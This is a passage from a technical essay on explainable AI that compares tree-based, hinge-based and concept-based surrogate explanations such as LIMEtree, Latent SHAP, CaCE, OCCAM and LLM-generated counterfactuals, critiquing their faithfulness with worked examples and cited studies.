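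Exact agreement on masked images doesn't make those images a good basis for an explanation. In one photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, the network gave "tennis ball" a probability of 99%. When the ball was blacked out, it predicted "golden retriever" with 97%, which makes sense. But it also predicted "golden retriever" when the ball was visible and the dog's face and two other regions were black. When the ball and one other region were black, it predicted "tennis ball" again. The tree reproduces these outputs correctly, but they probably reflect the network's response to black patches as much as anything it learned about dogs and balls.

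### When a line fits better than a tree

A tree does not always fit more closely. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compared three surrogates of a neural network on eight tabular datasets. The table gives each surrogate's R² on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Linear | Tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
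| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The ordinary tree beat the linear surrogate on six of the eight datasets and lost clearly on the other two. We'd expect such losses if the network's outputs change steadily with many columns at once. Suppose a model adds up ten independent columns, each spread evenly over the same range. A linear surrogate reproduces it exactly with ten coefficients and a constant, while a tree that cuts every column once in the middle has 1,024 leaves and an R² of only 0.75.

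The neural decision tree in the last column starts as an ordinary tree, but each cut becomes gradual. A normal cut returns −1 on one side and 1 on the other, while a gradual one returns tanh(γu), where u is the distance from the cut and γ sets the sharpness. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos set γ to 1, so a value 0.1 past the cut returns about 0.1, and a value 1 past it returns about 0.76. They then adjust all the cuts together to match the network.

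This improves the fit by giving up the on/off units. Each row now belongs partly to several leaves, and the surrogate's prediction mixes them. A path from root to leaf therefore accounts for only part of the prediction, though Bouyahia and Kalogeratos maintain that the tree remains interpretable because users can still trace such a path. The explanations also varied more between runs, with an average similarity of 0.82 on images of handwritten digits, compared with 0.98 for the linear surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation can raise the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but a user would have to run the software more than once to benefit.

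*Beyond Linear Surrogates* replaces the switches with hinge functions such as max(0, sugar − 40), which is zero up to 40 g and then rises with every gram. The method uses the model's outputs to choose where the function bends, much as a tree chooses its splits, but unlike a switch at 40 g, the hinge distinguishes 41 g from 79 g. Across five datasets and three types of model, its typical error was 65% lower than LIME's on average. Better sampling explains much of this gain, since LEMON, which keeps a linear surrogate but draws its samples close to x, had an error 47% lower than LIME's.

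Turning hinges back into one score per column can hide a column's effect. The paper takes each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and combines the contributions for each column. If a model's output rises by 2 for each unit increase in s, a pair of hinges at 40 can represent it as 2 · max(0, s − 40) − 2 · max(0, 40 − s), plus a constant. If the software adds the coefficients, 2 and −2, the column gets a score of zero even though its effect is strong and steady.

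### What it costs the reader

Even small trees can be hard to use. In a pilot study, Sokol and Flach tested eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning. They gave each person explanations from both LIME and LIMEtree for photographs divided into three regions, such as a cat, a dog and a ball, so each tree had at most eight leaves. The participants judged how the presence of one object affected the model's confidence in another, and answered 25% more questions correctly with LIMEtree. But all eight rated LIME as easy or very easy to use, and rated extracting explanations from the tree by hand as difficult or very difficult.

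Sokol and Flach suspect that participants misread the LIME explanations and were overconfident. This is plausible, since a coefficient for "dog" doesn't directly answer a question about the cat. But with only eight participants, the difference in correct answers is weak evidence. The difficulty ratings are more informative because they were unanimous and real explanations usually have more than three components.

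Software can make a tree easier to read. For images, it can show a rule with eight conditions as one picture with some regions blacked out, which is easy to take in however deep the tree is. Tables have no such display, so the reader has to work through all eight conditions on income, age and debts. Another option is to grow trees that give fewer and shorter rules. *Enhancing Cost-Sensitive Tree-Based XAI Surrogate Method* (2025) penalises classification errors differently, based on distances between the classes. It produced smaller rule sets and shorter rules on average than other tree-based and rule-based methods.

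The cuts may look arbitrary. If the model's labels change between a product with 62 g of sugar and one with 71 g, a typical tree program cuts halfway, at 66.5 g. Nutritionists don't use that number, and the program could cut at 70 g instead, because any cut between the two products gives the same purity on the sample. But if a dense sample shows that the output really does jump at 66.5 g, rounding would hide where the jump is. An auditor might want to see the exact threshold, because an odd one can be a sign that the model has fitted noise.

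Sokol and Flach prefer separate cuts for each explained row to shared bins, but separate cuts also make explanations harder to compare. One loan applicant could read that their income fell below 41,300, and another that theirs fell below 38,900. They couldn't tell whether the model treats them differently or the cuts differ only by chance between the two samples. Quartile bins fit the model less well, but they are the same for every applicant.

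Sokol and Flach accept that bins should be both pure and meaningful to the people who read them. They suggest, for instance, joining separate ranges into one component if that makes it easier to understand. Their score Q has no term for meaning, and they think one would be hard to define without a particular application in mind.

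## Can the on/off units be concepts that people already use?

Researchers can take the units from concepts people already have, such as "smiling" for a photograph or "high debt" for a loan application, rather than fitting them to the model's outputs. They can then ask how much each concept contributes to the output.

Concepts that people already use are easy to detect. CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, has 40 yes/no labels for each face, including "smiling" and "wearing hat", and a neural network can learn to predict them. Those predictions give an encoding, but the reconstruction map is harder because many different faces share the same 40 labels. Even with a stored photograph to start from, switching "smiling" off doesn't determine what the mouth should look like instead, or whether the eyes and cheeks should change too. Switching "high debt" off has the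 same problem. An applicant who owes 60,000 could instead owe nothing or 20,000, and people with less debt may also have different incomes.

Researchers have tried three ways around this: having people draw the components themselves, using software to estimate the missing outputs without building any inputs, and using a generative model to build a version of the input that lacks the concept.

### Components drawn by hand

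In *LIMEcraft*, the user outlines an object or uploads a finished outline, such as the border of a lesion from a medical dataset. An algorithm then divides the areas inside and outside the outline into superpixels separately, so no superpixel contains both lesion and healthy skin, and LIME runs as usual. The user can also change the outlined area's colour, size, position or angle, or remove it, and then query the model again.

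The researchers tried this on a network that sorts skin lesions into seven classes with 64.6% accuracy. They edited one photograph of a melanocytic nevus, an ordinary mole.

| Edit | Most probable class afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | Melanocytic nevus, 54.8% |
| Colour of the lesion changed | Benign keratosis, 99.8% |
| Lesion enlarged | Melanoma, 52.9% |
| Hairs removed | Melanoma, with nevus down to 33.5% |

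The first two edits separate colour from size, which a superpixel's coefficient cannot do. The paper says the effect of removing hairs was not drastic, but it changed the network's prediction from a harmless mole to a dangerous cancer. There was no control edit, such as repainting a few strips of bare skin. The output for this photograph may be fragile, since the network's original prediction was barely above 50%.

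In another test, on ten handwritten digits, explanations that used a hand-drawn outline varied less than LIME's when the researchers added noise to the images. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the outline stayed the same while LIME divided each noisy image into segments again.

The weak point is that users will not mark something they don't expect to matter, or a lesion they have overlooked, as *LIMEcraft* acknowledges. The algorithm still divides the rest of the picture into superpixels, so a strong effect there can show up, but only in those pieces. For example, a user who suspects that the model relies on the wolf's ears will outline them carefully and leave the snow split into superpixels.

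### Estimating the outputs without building the inputs

Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Latent SHAP*, do without the reconstruction map. They argue that LIME and SHAP require a fully invertible translation between model inputs and human features. That is a little too strong, since LIME for images never encodes a new picture, but it does need the direction that is missing here, from concepts back to pixels. Latent SHAP needs only the encoding:

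1. Mix the explained photograph's pixels with those of background photographs. Query f on the mixtures and encode each one, so that every output has a list of attributes attached.
2. Write down the attribute lists that SHAP needs, in which some attributes come from the explained face and the rest from background faces. No photographs exist for these lists.
3. Estimate the output for each list from the outputs in step 1.
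4. Fit Kernel SHAP's regression to the estimates.

The third step is a weighted average:

F̂(u) = Σ wᵢ(u) · f(xᵢ)

Here u is an attribute list and xᵢ is one of the pictures from step 1. The weights wᵢ(u) add up to 1 and are largest for pictures whose attributes are closest to u.

So f never receives the explained face with its smile removed. The estimate for "not smiling" comes from other pictures, which may differ from this one in many ways besides the smile. Suppose a model returns 1 for brightly lit photographs and 0 for dark ones, whether or not the face smiles. Half of the background faces smile, and 80% of those are brightly lit, compared with 20% of the others. If "smiling" is the only attribute and the estimate uses only background photographs with the matching attribute, the estimated output is 0.8 for a smiling face and 0.2 for any other, with an average of 0.5. The explanation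 of a smiling face then gives the smile a score of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, even though editing the smile out would not change the model's output.

The paper's experiments could not have revealed this. In the first, Bitton and colleagues explained a logistic regression on eight synthetic columns, using principal components, which are weighted sums of the columns, as the human features. This translation is invertible, so they could compare Latent SHAP with ordinary SHAP. With 200 background rows, the average cosine similarity between the two explanations was 0.93, where 1 means the same proportions. But principal components are uncorrelated, so the method had no correlated concepts to confuse, and all eight together contain everything in the row, so no information, such as lighting, was missing from them.

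In the second experiment, Bitton and colleagues used one network they had trained to predict CelebA's "attractive" label and another to identify the other 39 attributes. They found that the scores corresponded well to the correlations between the attributes and the label, with heavy makeup counting towards attractiveness and "male" counting against it. A method that measures correlation should produce this result. They did not remove the makeup from a photograph to see whether the classifier's prediction changed. The scores also changed with the size of the background set. For one face, "high cheekbones" was the seventh strongest attribute with 50 background photographs but was not among the top nine with 150.

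An auditor can still use a score like this to learn whether faces with heavy makeup get higher ratings than similar faces without it, whatever the reason. The score doesn't support the claim that makeup raised a particular person's rating.

### Generating the input without the concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, put the difference between the two claims into a formula. The causal effect of a concept C on a classifier is

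CaCE = E[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ]

where I is an image and "do" again marks a value that somebody sets. Without the "do", the formula compares the average output for images that happen to contain the concept with the average for images that don't.

They measured both on artificial pictures of a single red or green bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. The researchers could recolour any bar and query the network again, so they knew the true effect of colour. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. Recolouring had no effect on the trained network, but the plain difference in averages was 0.21. Even a perfect classifier that ignores colour would show a difference of 0.20, because with equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars, 60% of red bars are horizontal and 40% of green ones are.

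Most real concepts are harder to change than the colour of a bar, so Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, and gave it the class and the concept as separate inputs. They used it to generate pairs of images, each pair from a single random code, with the concept present in one image and absent in the other. They also used it to compress real images and rebuild them with the concept flipped.

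| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Random codes | Real images flipped | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

Random codes came close to the true effect every time, but they give only an average over a whole class. Explaining a single photograph requires the second method, which found about half of the true effect in two cases and almost none in the last. It did better on coloured digits, where its estimates stayed within 0.01 of the true values.

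Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell women from men, using photographs of faces in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. When they used the autoencoder to remove one woman's glasses from her photograph, the probability of "woman" fell from 0.88 to 0.40. With a classifier trained on a nearly balanced set, removing another person's glasses lowered that probability only from 0.94 to 0.92.

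The weakness of this approach is that the generator learns from data with the same correlations. If cars and bicycles usually appear together, a generator asked for a bicycle may also add a car, and the car's effect is then attributed to the bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest a check using a dummy concept assigned to images at random, whose effect should be zero. On the coloured digits, it was 0.003. Passing this check proves little, because a random label has no correlations for the generator to learn, though failing it would be a bad sign.

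Later methods used different generators. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) learns the adjustable aspects of the data along with the generator, so an aspect can affect the classifier's output without having a name. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) use an existing face generator without retraining it in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*. They score how necessary and how sufficient an attribute is for the classifier's output.

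### Removing whatever has a name

*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) assembles the procedure from general-purpose models. A vision-language model lists the concepts in a photograph, without a fixed vocabulary. A segmentation model, SAM3, finds each concept's pixels, and an inpainting model, LaMa, paints over them. The concept's score is the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence. OCCAM removes each concept separately, so the score measures the effect of a single deletion rather than an average over the cube.

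In a test of a ResNet-50 on about 15,000 photographs, removing the most influential concept from each one cut the classifier's confidence by 94% on average, compared with 84% for an earlier method that needs access to the network's internals. These measures don't adjust for the area painted over, and the researchers excluded only masks that covered at least 99% of the image. A method that proposes "dog" will therefore cause bigger drops than one that proposes "ear", even if its explanations are no better.

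The names also imply distinctions that the masks cannot test. In one example, OCCAM collects results for photographs of macaws, and a language model summarises them. Removing "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" or "plumage" caused very large drops, while removing "beak" or "eye" caused small ones. According to the summary, the classifier relies more on high-level categories than on the shape of the beak or eye. But the first five names presumably all pick out nearly the same pixels, those of the whole bird, so painting over them removes the beak and the eye as well. The results also fit a classifier that recognises macaws by any one of several parts, or one that responds mainly to colour.

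For volleyball pictures, OCCAM lists "youth" among the most important concepts for SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. Youth has no pixels of its own, so the segmentation model can only mark a young person or part of one, and inpainting then removes that region. To test whether youth itself matters, someone would have to make the player look older while keeping her in the picture.

Russo and colleagues argue that the drops reflect real causal effects and not traces of the inpainting, because the edited photographs as a set closely resemble the originals. But a close resemblance doesn't show what the classifier responded to, and the same is true when inpainting is used to fill masked regions.

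### Rewriting a text

Text suits this approach better, because a language model can change a concept without deleting anything. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompt a language model to rewrite a restaurant review so that, for instance, the opinion of the ambience turns from good to bad. The score is f's output for the new review minus its output for the old one. In the earlier invented hiring example, changing "He led the team" to "She led the team" would show the fall from 0.7 to 0.5, which deleting words could not show.

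The prompt also has to list the concepts that must stay the same. Gat and colleagues identify these from a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which. Confounders, which influence both the changed concept and the outcome, stay fixed. Mediators, through which the changed concept affects the outcome, may change too, unless the user wants only the direct effect. The user has to supply the graph, and a wrong graph leads to the wrong rewrites.

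They propose that any such explanation should at least be order-faithful, meaning that it ranks one concept's effect above another's exactly when the true causal effect is larger. They prove that explanations from approximate counterfactuals always meet this requirement, and that a method based only on observed data can fail it after a small change in how the data arise, such as the addition of a hidden confounder like the lighting in the smile example. The first half of the proof sets f's average output on the rewritten texts equal to its average under a true intervention. The two averages would differ if the language model made a review angrier whenever it made the ambience worse.

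Rewriting is slow and expensive. Gat and colleagues instead match each text with an existing one that differs in the concept but has the same confounder values, which is up to 1,000 times faster. Like Latent SHAP, matching uses the model's outputs on other inputs. It is less prone to lighting-type errors because it holds the known confounders fixed, but it cannot control for unknown ones.

Checking any of these methods requires knowing the true effect. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) get it by controlling how the texts are generated. They link concepts such as race, education and experience with equations, and a language model turns each set of values into a text, using a fixed template and persona. To change a concept, they set its new value, let the equations update everything that depends on it, and have the model generate the text again with the randomness switched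 off. They did this for CVs, symptom descriptions and accounts of workplace violence, and used the pairs of original and changed texts to test explanations of five models. Matching worked best overall, though there was still a lot of room for improvement.

The benchmark's true effect of a concept includes changes that the concept causes in other concepts. Suppose, in an invented version, that changing an applicant's gender from man to woman also shortens her experience from eight years to six, because the equations contain that link. A model that reads only the years of experience lowers its score from 0.7 to 0.6, so the benchmark records an effect of −0.1 for gender. That number correctly describes how the model treats women in the simulated world, but it doesn't show whether the model reads gender directly. Conditional and marginal averaging also differ on whether an input that the model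 doesn't read can receive credit.

### What makes a unit meaningful?

All three routes assume that somebody has chosen good concepts. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Only 30 gave even a brief definition, and only one measured interpretability directly in a user study. From their own projects they drew up a list of properties that people can need separately:

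| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | No unfamiliar codes | "Age", not "x12" |
| Human-worded | The user's natural phrasing | "The child has no siblings", not "has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity that people can reason about | Humidity, not its logarithm |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to think it relates to the outcome | Horsepower, for a car's top speed |
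| Abstract concept | Several measurements combined in the user's language | "Participation" in an online course |
| Trackable | Linked to the raw data behind it | An average heart rate with its curve |
| Simulatable | The user could recalculate it | "Total miles per year", not "yearly miles" |

The list explains some failures that the word "interpretable" alone would not. Social workers who screened reports of child abuse saw a risk score with explanations in plain English, but the features still caused most of their confusion and distrust. The list also applies to the choice of bins. Zytek and colleagues prefer "foothills" and "alpine" to an equal-width range such as 2,525 to 3,192 metres, though a model's output may not change at the tree line.

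Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, turn agreement with experts into a number. For surgical images, surgeons have outlined the organs. A component's score is its overlap with the best-matching organ, meaning the pixels they share divided by the pixels in either. Each pixel receives the score of its component (the average, if it belongs to several), and the FIXScore is the average over all pixels. In an invented image of ten pixels, six show the liver and four the gallbladder:

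| Components | FIXScore |
|---|---|
| The two organs | 1.00 |
| Two halves of five pixels each | 0.82 |
| The whole image | 0.60 |
| Ten single pixels | 0.20 |

The whole image beats single pixels because the organs are large. The result was similar on real data from gallbladder operations, where treating the entire image as one component scored 0.46, ahead of the segmentation model SAM at 0.36 and LIME's quickshift at 0.27. But one component allows only two presence vectors, one for the full image and one for none of it, so an explanation built on them can't distinguish liver from gallbladder. On chest X-rays, quickshift scored higher than the whole image, 0.34 to 0.22. For text, single words did better than phrases or sentences on both datasets.

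The FIXScore calculation doesn't involve the model f, so the same components get the same score whether f uses the gallbladder or a reflection from the surgeon's lamp.

In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) extend the benchmark to explanations that language models write. Software splits an explanation into separate claims, discards those without a basis in the input, and compares the rest with criteria that experts have approved. They found that models that perform well at a task don't necessarily explain it the way experts would. In their example, two models correctly predict a high risk of sepsis. The first model's explanation mentions the patient's age of 37 and visible distress and scores low, while the second's mentions fever and a fast heartbeat and scores high. But if the first model did use the patient's age, its explanation was accurate, and training it to score higher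 would teach it to hide its use of age.

### Transferring names and matching inferences

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, set two conditions for naming a machine's unit after a human concept. They imagine a person turning knobs, one for each concept, and watching the units respond. The unit must respond only to that concept's knob, and its value must move in one direction, on average, as the knob turns. A smile detector that also reacts to lipstick fails the first condition. One that gives its highest reading for a faint smile and a lower one for a broad grin fails the second.

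Accuracy on labelled photographs doesn't guarantee either condition. If most smiling people in the data wear lipstick, a detector can be right most of the time and still confuse smiling with wearing lipstick. Marconato and colleagues discuss a related problem, "concept leakage", in which units trained to record only a figure's shape and size also carry information about its position. An explanation that uses leaky units attributes effects to the wrong concepts. Latent SHAP links faces to attributes only through a trained detector, so it has this problem in addition to the correlations.

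The knob test examines the encoding. Marconato and colleagues treat interpretability separately from an explanation's faithfulness to the model, so a perfectly named unit can have nothing to do with f.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, bring the model back in. They call a model m interpretable to a user if two paths always lead to the same result:

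τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Here τ translates into the user's terms, and h is the user's reasoning. On the left, we translate the model's output; on the right, we translate the input and the user works out the answer. For an image of a green zero, the user is told "not one, not red" and should conclude "even" whenever the model's output means "even". The definition is relative to a user and allows degrees, since the two results may agree for only some inputs.

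Checking every input is infeasible even for tiny pictures. A picture of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2^100 versions, or about 10^30. (The paper says this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, but that number is about fifty powers of ten larger.) The check becomes feasible if a few concepts contain everything in the input that affects the output, since ten yes/no concepts give only 1,024 cases. Whether "smiling", "makeup" and the other concepts contain everything that f uses has to be tested, and the familiarity of the words is not evidence that they do.

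### What people have been asked to do

The definition suggests a direct experiment in which two groups of people predict the outputs of the same model, one from inputs described in superpixels and the other from inputs described in hand-drawn parts, to see which group predicts better. The available studies measure related things but do not make this comparison.

*LIMEcraft*'s study comes close in design. Twenty people examined the same Inception network on five photographs, with LIME's automatic superpixels and with their own. They rated LIMEcraft higher on every question, most clearly on where the boundaries lay. But the ratings were opinions, and participants didn't have to predict an output or find a planted fault. LIMEcraft also had editing tools that LIME lacked, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the units. Participants disagreed about whether the edits made weaknesses easier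 to detect.

Zytek and colleagues describe two studies that measured how well people performed a task. In one, participants classified images from a few superpixels that either other people or SHAP had selected as most important. The human selection was not necessarily more helpful than SHAP's. The study varied which superpixels participants saw, but not how the images were divided into superpixels. In the other, 35 people received the definition and formula of a feature and had to calculate its value on new data. This tested whether they understood the feature, but didn't involve a model.

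### When the familiar concept is not the one in use

One of the child-welfare experts objected to an explanation in which missing dates of birth for two parents lowered the predicted risk, because she couldn't imagine how that would protect a child. By the standard of meaningfulness, this feature is a poor unit, but the model used it. An explanation restricted to concepts that made sense to her would have spread its effect over other features, hiding the oddity that most needed attention. The compression level of a photograph can similarly affect what an image network recognises, though nobody would put it on a list of familiar concepts.

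Each route therefore needs a test on the model itself.

| Route | Test | Result that counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn components | Make the same edit to an equally large area that should not matter | The output changes about as much |
| Latent SHAP | Photograph a few people with and without the attribute, in the same light | The outputs don't change in the direction of the score |
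| Generated or rewritten inputs | Check the edited inputs for other concepts, with separate detectors or human readers | Other concepts changed too |

Another test takes less work and covers the whole list of concepts at once. Following the purity criterion for bins, we group inputs by their concepts and measure how much f's outputs vary within each group. In the invented smiling-faces example, the outputs have a variance of 0.25 overall and 0.16 within each group, so "smiling" leaves 64% of the variation unexplained, and something outside the list must account for it.

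A low figure is harder to interpret. If every smiling face were brightly lit and every other face dark, the outputs within each group would be identical, and "smiling" would predict the model's output perfectly. The model would still be responding to the light, but we could only discover this by testing it on a photograph of someone smiling in the dark.
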